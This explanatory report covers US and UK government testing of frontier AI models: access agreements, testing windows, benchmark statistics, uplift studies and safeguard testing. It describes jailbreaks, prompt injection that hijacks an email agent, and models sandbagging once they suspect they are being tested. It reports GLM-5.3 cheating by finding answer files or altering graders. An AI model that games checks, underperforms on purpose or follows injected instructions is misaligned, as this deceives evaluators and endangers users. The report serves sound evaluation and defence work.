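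The problem is common among outside testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest "entirely" on the companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies choose. That overlooks government evaluations in the United States and Britain, but it fairly describes much of the private market. Publicly funded bodies can have ties to AI companies too. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, will get up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

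### Whether government can match the companies' expertise

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the free market should produce standard tests and that compulsory government tests would slow American developers down. A related doubt is whether a government office can know enough to test a model well. Developers employ far more engineers, pay them better and have watched the model throughout its training. They know which tools and instructions get the best results from it, and an outsider who doesn't may underestimate its abilities. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a 2026 commentary from Federal News Network, instead responds to this weakness by calling for the government to rebuild its own expertise.

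UK AISI's record shows that a well-funded public body can do skilled work. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google. The New York Times reported that by May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that its red team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is good evidence that government testers can attack a model well, but weaker evidence that they understand it as well as its makers do, because finding one gap takes less understanding than closing them all. The newspaper also reported that the institute's researchers are not told how the top models are trained, though the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The researchers may get some of this information, but much less than the companies' own staff.

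Supporters of government testing usually answer sceptics by saying that the government knows things about attackers that companies don't. The hacking expert in NIST's February notice would compare what models can do with adversaries' real tactics, and check that the tests use realistic targets. American intelligence might know, for example, that a hostile group has stolen plans for a power grid's control system but can't write the software to exploit them. A model that can write that software would be a serious danger even if its overall hacking score were unremarkable. The developer would have no way of knowing this. Hiring former intelligence officers would help only a little, because they lose access to current secrets when they leave and can't share the old ones.

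This is a strong argument for government testing, but a weaker one for testing by the Commerce centre in particular. Most of the secret knowledge about hackers is at the NSA, and the centre can use it only if it has enough cleared staff or if other agencies lend theirs. Even then, it may be unable to explain a finding to the developer's engineers, who would have to fix the problem but mostly lack clearances. In biology and chemistry, where the centre's role is larger, it needs the same kind of help from the national laboratories and defence agencies.

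Government testers also need knowledge of the model, which secret knowledge about attackers can't replace. They can work out some of this themselves, given time, but they need the developer to tell them how the model was trained and whether they have the version customers will get.

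## Arranging access to a model before release

Before the Commerce centre can test an unreleased model, it must sign an access agreement with the developer that sets out which version it will get, where the model will run, who may use it and for how long. No full text of such an agreement appears to be public, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration disclosed no details of its 2026 agreements. Most public information about the agreements comes from two short NIST announcements, published in August 2024 and May 2026.

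### The terms of the agreements

The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memorandums of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding. The centre has since renegotiated them to match its new mission. It is unclear whether the current versions, or the 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, are any more binding. Even a non-binding memorandum is useful, because the two sides can argue about access before a launch date is near.

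The agreements cover testing both before and after release. In 2024 NIST described access to each company's "major new models", without defining "major". The 2026 announcement omits that phrase but doesn't promise access to every model. Testing after release matters because a developer can change a model that is already on sale, for instance by letting it control a web browser. The centre can also finish slow tests that it began before the launch.

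NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards, which suggests that the practice is common but not required. An agreement needs to specify which safeguards to remove. A developer might switch off the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents but leave in place the training that makes the model refuse them. The testers would then be measuring refusals, at least in part, when they wanted to measure knowledge.

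The 2026 agreements also allow work in classified settings, which testers need when the test questions would reveal secrets, such as a weakness in a power grid. The developer's engineers can help with such a test only if they have security clearances. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, advises developers to think about clearances before the government asks for a classified evaluation.

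Evaluators from other agencies may take part. They bring knowledge the centre lacks, but each extra agency means more people handling an unreleased product. Developers will also want to know who can receive the findings. The Commerce Department's export-control office forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and the announced terms don't specify whether the centre may give that office test results. A developer that fears it will has a reason to share less with the centre.

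Finally, the developer gets feedback. In 2024 the centre planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with UK AISI. The 2026 announcement refers instead to "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention UK AISI. Some evidence suggests that the feedback leads to repairs. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described concrete security improvements that followed from the centre's joint tests with UK AISI. The centre and the companies all benefit from reporting these improvements, but a company has little reason to invent a security flaw in its own product.

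NIST did not list the models behind its May 2026 count of more than 40 completed evaluations, or break the count down by developer or result. It is also unclear what counts as one evaluation. A model the centre tested for both hacking and biology might count once or twice, and a retest after release might count again. If they all came after the first agreements, the centre averaged about two evaluations a month. That is a fast pace for six small teams, so some evaluations were probably much narrower than a full examination of a new flagship model.

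### Choosing the kind of access

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's machines and the testers send it tasks through an interface over a secure connection. The developer's engineers can fix faults quickly, and the weights never leave the company. But the developer may be able to see what the testers ask. If the questions are classified, or show which attacks the government fears most, the model has to run on machines that the government controls. The government must then find the computing power and protect the weights from theft by foreign intelligence services.

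The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 seems to favour tight control. Mitchell reported that it calls for storing the model in a high-security environment, keeping detailed logs of who uses it, and limiting employees' access. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, but that the government now felt ready for a developer to "just give us your tool".

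Testers who work without the developer's guidance are more independent, but they are also more likely to underestimate the model. They can check for this by running a few of the developer's tests. If their scores are much lower than the developer's, they are probably doing something wrong.

Testers also have to decide how much of the model's workings they need to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it from customers, partly because a competitor could train a model on it. Suppose a model fails eight of ten hacking tasks. A tester who sees only the answers would conclude that it is a weak hacker. The reasoning might show that in five of the eight failures the model wrote that it was probably being tested and then stopped trying, which would be more worrying than a lack of skill.

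Access to a model's internals, meaning the numerical activity inside the network as it works, can sometimes reveal things that the written reasoning leaves out. It requires specialised tools and either the weights or a lot of help from the developer. For most tests of dangerous capabilities, the written reasoning is probably more useful relative to the effort of getting it. A tester who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities has more reason to ask for both. Neither NIST announcement mentions reasoning or internals.

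Testing an early version gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. But later training can make the model more capable, so a low score may be out of date by launch. Results from the final version apply directly to the product, but by then the company has set a release date and any serious repair is expensive. At a White House meeting in August 2026, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Mitchell. It would be better to do most of the testing on an early version and repeat a small set of tests on the final one.

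Testers have reason to ask for the model both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could get from the model by breaking through them or stealing the weights, while tests with safeguards show how hard they are to break through. The version without safeguards is more dangerous if it leaks, so a developer might reasonably let fewer people use it or keep it on its own machines.

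### The dispute over 90, 14 and 30 days

The announcements of the centre's agreements don't set a period for testing. Executive Order 14409 sets one for the separate, NSA-led review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The version that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026 would have given the government access for up to 90 days, according to the draft text in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand.

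WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. Some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to a CNN story carried by the broadcaster KRDO. A source told Axios that Sacks then secured the 30 days in the signed order (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

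A long testing period before release allows slower tests and leaves time to fix problems, but the developer loses sales while it waits, and a rival may launch first. A three-month wait could use up much of the time a new model is ahead of its competitors, and companies can stay out of a voluntary scheme that costs them so much. Sacks reportedly also argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could help China catch up, and that a voluntary review might later become compulsory.

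*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the 30 days as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and officials sympathetic to the industry. It also points out that the main developers had already agreed to pre-release tests by the Commerce centre, so the order largely extends an existing practice to more agencies. If so, both the fears and the hopes about the order were exaggerated. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry in an order otherwise much like the draft.

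The signed order allows access for "up to" 30 days, which sets a maximum but no minimum. This period comes before the release to trusted partners, and the public release may come much later. Anthropic shared its Mythos model with 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The White House then opposed the company's plan to add another 70, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Testers could make good use of such a partner stage if they kept their access during it, but the order doesn't provide for that.

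The order also does not state what the 30 days are for, as Just Security notes. Press coverage suggested that officials would use them to find and deal with vulnerabilities. Thirty days may be enough to measure how well a model hacks, but it is far too short for every hospital and water utility to repair the flaws that such a model could find.

Developers also have trouble planning for the window. Levi and colleagues advise them to consider adding up to 30 days to their release schedules. But the framework covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and Mitchell reported that it doesn't clearly define either. A company just behind the leaders may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. Semafor added that companies that weren't at the White House briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

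### An illustrative 30-day schedule

The schedule below is invented. It assumes the agreement is already in place, the test questions are ready, and the developer supplies the model both with and without safeguards on the first day.

| Days | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Connect to the model, record its exact version and repeat some of the developer's own tests | Confirmation that the set-up works |
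| 4–9 | Run automated benchmarks several times on the version without safeguards | First capability scores |
| 10–18 | Improve the tools and instructions, allow more time on failed tasks, and ask specialists to judge the biology and chemistry answers | A better estimate of what the model can do |
| 10–18 | In a second team, attack the version with safeguards | A list of ways past the safeguards |
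| 19–21 | Brief the developer on the most serious findings | Feedback while there is time to act |
| 22–27 | Repeat the relevant tests after the developer's repairs, on the version intended for release | Evidence on whether the repairs work |
| 28–30 | Finish the report and list the tests that did not fit | A record for officials and the developer |

Automated benchmarks fit easily into the time available, because computers can run many tasks at once. Red-teaming fits too, but if a team finds nothing in nine days, it has shown only that the safeguards can withstand nine days of attack. With 14 days of access, testers would have to report their findings before they had finished testing, and they couldn't check the fixes.

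Uplift studies with human participants are the hardest tests to fit into a 30-day window. Suppose a study needs three weeks for ethical approval, two to recruit people, four for them to work through laboratory procedures with or without the model, and three to analyse the results. The total of 12 weeks, or 84 days, would just have fitted into the draft order's 90 days. Even if the researchers got approval and recruited everyone in advance, the remaining seven weeks would be too long.

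A smaller exercise, in which each participant spends a day writing a plan, could be done before release if participants were ready to start, but it would show less about whether they could carry the plan out. The centre could also run the full study on the developer's previous model and use benchmarks to estimate how much the new one adds. Or it could start the study before release and finish it afterwards, while the developer kept stricter safeguards in place until the results came in.

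The schedule has almost no slack. If the connection fails for five days, the testers have to give up either searching for the model's full ability or checking repairs. Giving up the search is worse, because they then can't tell from a low score whether the model is weak or the test was hurried.

### How access goes wrong

A developer that keeps adjusting a model after the centre tests it may release a version that no outsider has examined. One sign of this is that the version number in the system card doesn't match the one in the testers' records. Another is that the scores change when the centre tests the public model as an ordinary customer. To be fair, that comparison has to use the centre's earlier results from the version with safeguards.

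Any comparison of two test results also has to allow for chance. If a model solves about 60% of 200 tasks, two runs can differ by up to about ten percentage points through luck alone (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.096). A fall from 60% to 55% could therefore be chance, but a rise to 75% would need another explanation. An agreement can avoid some of the work of explaining such differences by requiring the developer to report changes made after the test and by stating which changes require a new test.

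The model can also arrive late. Under a limit of "up to 30 days", a developer that gives access eight days before its planned release is still within the terms. A test report should give both the first day of working access and the release date, so that readers can see how long the testers had. A list of subjects the testers never reached may also indicate a delay. An agreement could guard against late access by setting a minimum period that starts when the testers can use the model.

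Testers sometimes never receive a model, and the developer may not be the only one responsible. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that, during the argument over the 90-day draft, a tech industry source asked whether the government's window would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries' testers. The shorter window did not settle that question.

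In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House had asked the companies to hold the models back because it wanted to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). No agreement between UK AISI and a developer could have prevented the models being withheld, because the White House was a third party with power over the developer.

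A test report may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, so there are good reasons for confidentiality terms. But if the terms forbid any statement of findings, the public learns only that a test took place and cannot tell a clean result from an alarming one. A developer can then mention the government's test in its publicity without revealing how the model did.

The centre and the developer can avoid the worst of this by agreeing on a minimum public statement before the test, while neither knows the result. The statement could give the model's exact version, the dates, the kind of access, the subjects tested and the tests left unfinished, none of which would help a competitor or an attacker much. If the developer refuses, a private test will often still be worth doing, because the developer can fix faults even if they are never made public.

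## Testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold

The Commerce centre has to find out how much a model could contribute to serious harm and how well its safeguards prevent that. Most of the centre's tests of unreleased American models stay private. The evaluations of individual models that NIST lists for 2026 are the best public guide to the centre's current methods, and all of them cover Chinese models with downloadable weights.

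### The steps of an evaluation

NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks divides the work into three stages, according to Executive Gov's summary: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which adds debugging the test and running experiments to bring out a model's full ability. In practice, testing takes about seven steps.

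1. State the threat. The testers describe an attacker, what the attacker already has, and what would count as a dangerous result. "Criminals with a stolen password but no skilled programmer take over a company's network" is specific enough to test. "Misuse in cyberspace" is not.
2. Choose tasks that stand for the steps the attacker would have to take. Benchmarks suit tasks with a clear, stable and checkable result, such as breaking into a program. They work less well where people have to judge the answer, as with a laboratory plan.
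3. Elicit the model's full ability by trying different instructions, tools and computing budgets. Small choices matter. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer had supplied.
4. Set a baseline, which can be an older model, a human expert, or people working without the model. It means more that a model completed a simulated attack if the same attack would take an expert 20 hours.
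5. Run repeated trials, because a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time.
6. Analyse the results, with a margin of error.
7. Check for leaked answers and for cheating.

The fifth step affects how to read a headline. The security research firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks "at least once", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Success at least once is the right measure if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but the average success rate is more useful if the first failure would set off an alarm.

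Answers leak when a benchmark's questions appear on the internet and end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. Testers can write new questions and keep them private, or compare a model's scores on public and private tests of similar difficulty.

A model cheats when it reaches the right result by a method the testers ruled out. It might find the file that contains the answers, or change the program that marks its work. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating in this sense. Testers usually have to read the records of a model's actions to notice cheating. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100 and the records show that it cheated on 12. A score of 60 is too high, but 48 may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the 12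 without cheating. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. The same records can show whether the model suspected it was being tested.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026

The centre published its first evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, combines results from nine benchmarks in five subjects into one estimate of how far the model trails the leading American models.

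The centre didn't need DeepSeek's consent, because it could download the published weights and run the model on cloud servers. NIST describes doing this for both DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models, without sending any questions to the developers' own services. The developer therefore can't refuse the test, see the questions or substitute a different version. But the centre has to find the right settings without help from the developer's engineers, and it can't test the model until the weights are published, when attackers can download them too.

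The centre compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and the highest reasoning effort. For tasks that took many steps, it ran every model in the same simple agent program, with the same limit on how much text the model could process.

| Subject and benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
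|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | – | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
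| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking exercises. In PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, the model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The version of ARC-AGI-2 that the centre used is also unpublished, although a few outside parties may have seen its puzzles.

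To get the combined score, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

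Finally, the centre plotted the scores of the leading American and Chinese models against their release dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier, and the centre took that interval as its estimate of the gap between the two countries' leading models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, the gap appeared to be about two months.

Random error can't explain much of that difference. If GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro corresponds to eight months, the 28-point margin of error corresponds to about two weeks. The choice of tests matters far more. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on average in science and mathematics, but fell behind it in hacking, software and abstract reasoning. A larger share of science benchmarks would have produced a smaller gap.

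NIST says the centre committed to the set of tests before seeing the results. This rules out picking the tests that made DeepSeek look worst, though a choice made in advance can still favour one side. A better defence is that the mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the leading models, as all four scored at least 90% on each.

Another possible objection is that outsiders can't check PortBench, where DeepSeek did badly, although the centre plans to publish a detailed description of it. DeepSeek scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. DeepSeek's drop therefore isn't necessarily a sign of leaked answers, since PortBench may simply separate strong models from weaker ones better.

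The hacking score, arguably the most important one for a national security tester, also has a problem. The centre ran only some of the 285 exercises on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used item response theory to estimate the rest. That is reasonable if the same exercises are hard for DeepSeek's model as for other models, but the estimate could miss any unusual strengths.

A critic could also suspect that the centre failed to get the best performance from a rival country's model. To check its set-up, the centre reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, but that is a multiple-choice science test and doesn't use the agent program needed for hacking and software tasks. NIST acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, agent program and text limits. The same limits applied to every model, so the ranking is more trustworthy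 than the individual scores.

The centre may be biased, because its duties include promoting American dominance of international standards, which gives it an interest in finding a large gap. But it probably isn't trying only to flatter American companies, since it also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive on tasks that both models solved.

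### What changed with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre published its assessment a month later. The assessment used most of the same benchmarks but no longer listed ARC-AGI-2. It also gave a standard error for almost every score, fitted a separate scale for hacking, and added tests of safeguards.

The main new hacking benchmark was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

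The centre judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. The UK's AI Security Institute, testing separately, also found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks and comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. The two teams' agreement makes it less likely that a faulty set-up produced either result.

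The centre turned off the external filters on the American models but did not remove the refusals that all the models had learned in training, so some scores may still understate what the models can do.

GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The centre published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

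So the centre's public testing became faster and narrower over the summer. The speed helps defenders, because an assessment of a downloadable model is most useful to them in the first weeks after the model's release. But it also makes progress harder to track, since each change of benchmarks makes it harder to compare the gap in one report with the gap in the next.

### How much a score can tell

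A benchmark score can be used to estimate how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, or how well it would do on questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The two estimates can be the same number, but the second has a larger margin of error because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions.

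Take a benchmark of 100 questions that a model tries five times each. It answers half of them correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so its average is 50%. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of trials per question. Two kinds of variation matter:

- W, the variation within a question, is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. Here it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for every question.
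- V, the variation between questions, is the average squared distance of p from the overall average. Here every p is 0.4 away from 0.5, so V is 0.16.

The standard errors are then:

On these questions: √(W ÷ (n × k)) = √(0.09 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

On questions of this kind: √((V + W ÷ k) ÷ n) = √((0.16 + 0.018) ÷ 100) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points

A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the model's score is 50% give or take about 3 points on this benchmark, and about 8 points on similar questions. With 50 trials per question instead of five, the standard error falls to 0.4 points for this benchmark but only to 4.0 for similar questions. To halve the error for similar questions, the testers need 400 questions.

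A common shortcut treats all 500 answers as independent and equally likely to be correct, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500)). The shortcut overstates the uncertainty about this benchmark and understates the uncertainty about others like it.

Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary from one question to another and how much they vary when a model repeats the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, gives an example from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table problems varied less when the models repeated the same problem, but more from one problem to another.

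Keller and colleagues recommend methods called generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. The centre's version of item response theory is closely related. When Keller and colleagues tried their approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower margins of error than simple averaging in many cases. It can also identify questions that are suspiciously hard, perhaps because the official answer is wrong. The methods require extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across questions, and the margins are only as reliable as those assumptions.

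The second kind of accuracy usually matters more to a government tester, because attackers won't use the benchmark's own exercises. The error the centre published for GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond applies to this kind of accuracy. The model solved 39.3% of 285 exercises, and the formula for one attempt at each gives √(0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 285), or 2.9 percentage points, which matches the figure NIST reports.

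The ExploitBench error of 0.9 points looks too small for that purpose, given that the test covers only 41 flaws, all in one piece of software. Counting each of the 16 milestones for each flaw, in each of three runs, as an independent trial would produce an error of that size. But the milestones are successive stages of the same attack, so a model that fails early will usually miss the later ones too. A joint report with UK AISI, first published six days after the GLM-5.2 assessment, gave the same model 24% instead of 21.4%. Different settings may explain the change, but it is a reason not to rely on differences of two or three points.

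Tests of safeguards raise another statistical problem, because even the hoped-for result of no successful attacks doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and all of them fail. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the test can rule out rates above about 1% with the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this limit, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail.

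At a rate of 1%, someone who sends 10,000 requests would get about 100 dangerous answers. This calculation assumes that real attackers will do what the testers did. Three hundred slightly reworded versions of one request are closer to a single attempt than to 300 separate ones, and adding more versions would not show how the model would respond to a new kind of attack.

### Uplift studies and the DualChem benchmark

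Uplift studies, the subject of NIST's draft SP 2400-801, measure how much a model helps people, which a benchmark can't do. In a typical study, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. Both groups get the same task and internet access, and one also gets the model. The task is a harmless substitute for a dangerous one, such as growing a safe microbe with techniques that would also work for a pathogen. Experts then mark the results, preferably without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

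Small studies can easily miss a real effect, so a finding of "no significant uplift" may only mean that the study was too small. For example, if 20% of people succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, which would be alarming. But with 20 people in each group, the difference has a standard error of about 14 percentage points (√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20)), so the 20-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers would need about 80 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size.

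The results also depend on who takes part. Students may give up sooner than a determined attacker would. A result for novices also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who might get less help from a model with the basics and more with the hardest step. Because such studies are slow and expensive, testers often use benchmarks to decide which models need one.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the centre, falls between a test of capability and a test of safeguards. Experts selected its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecule design and synthesis procedures, and doctoral-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks consisted mostly of openly harmful requests. Scale's Madhu Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, since the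 same process could make a useful material or a harmful one.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Their judgements of a question's seriousness often differed from the experts', and even when they identified an answer as open to misuse, they usually gave it. Sehwag had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

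Sehwag described the benchmark as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get, but these results measure only the models' accuracy and willingness to answer. Measuring uplift would also require finding out what a novice could do with the answers and what the same novice could find elsewhere. A model that is wrong half the time might even slow down a novice who can't tell which answers are right.

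The finding about refusals is easier to use, because a developer could train its model to weigh risk against benefit and run the test again. The developer would also have to check that the model doesn't refuse legitimate requests. Most people who ask how to make a protein have a legitimate reason, and a model that refused them all would score as very safe on this test.

### Testing the safeguards

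When a developer runs a model on its own machines, an attacker has to get past both the model's trained refusals and the developer's filters. Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces only the refusals, and can remove those by modifying the weights. The centre tests the safeguards on these models by prompting them, without modifying the weights, so its results are a minimum estimate of how easy the models are to misuse.

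For its assessment of GLM-5.2, the centre wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. It sent them as written, then again using the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get around a refusal). GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The centre then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which require building a working attack but don't mention a criminal aim, and it refused none of them.

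This suggests that the safeguards responded mainly to openly stated bad intentions, which a real attacker has no reason to reveal. The weakness is hard to correct because a filter that blocked all work on attacks would also block security researchers, who build working attacks to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix.

The centre also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so counting only refusals would have overstated the danger of some jailbreaks. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test did not check whether answers were correct, so a confident answer that wouldn't help anyone make a weapon still counts against a model's safeguards.

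A third kind of test covers attacks on the model's own user. An AI agent that reads someone's email may find a stranger's message with hidden instructions, such as to forward private files. If the agent follows them, the stranger has hijacked it. The centre set up a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. It chose the best attack for each situation on one set of examples and measured its success on another, so that luck in the choice would not inflate the result.

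None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The centre then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks and improving the best ones. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models. Testing with only the public attacks would have given it a perfect score. Real attackers also adapt, so the automated search is more realistic, although the centre used it for only one type of attack.

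Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, so its figures deserve some caution. But they are consistent with the centre's finding on the previous model, and suggest that Z.ai's two-week delay did not produce strong safeguards.

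### Joint tests with the UK institute

The Commerce centre and UK AISI have tested models together, some of them before release, since the American body was called US AISI. They can divide the work, check each other's results and use the same tools. The centre also uses Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, in evaluations it runs alone.

Their most detailed recent joint report is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The institutes released their results on the 23rd. Without the weights, they depended on how the model was hosted and could run only some of their usual tests.

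Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not gain complete control over what the target program does, the most serious outcome, with any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models gained such control with an average of 20.

The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

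The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. One success in ten attempts shows that such an attack is possible, but it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

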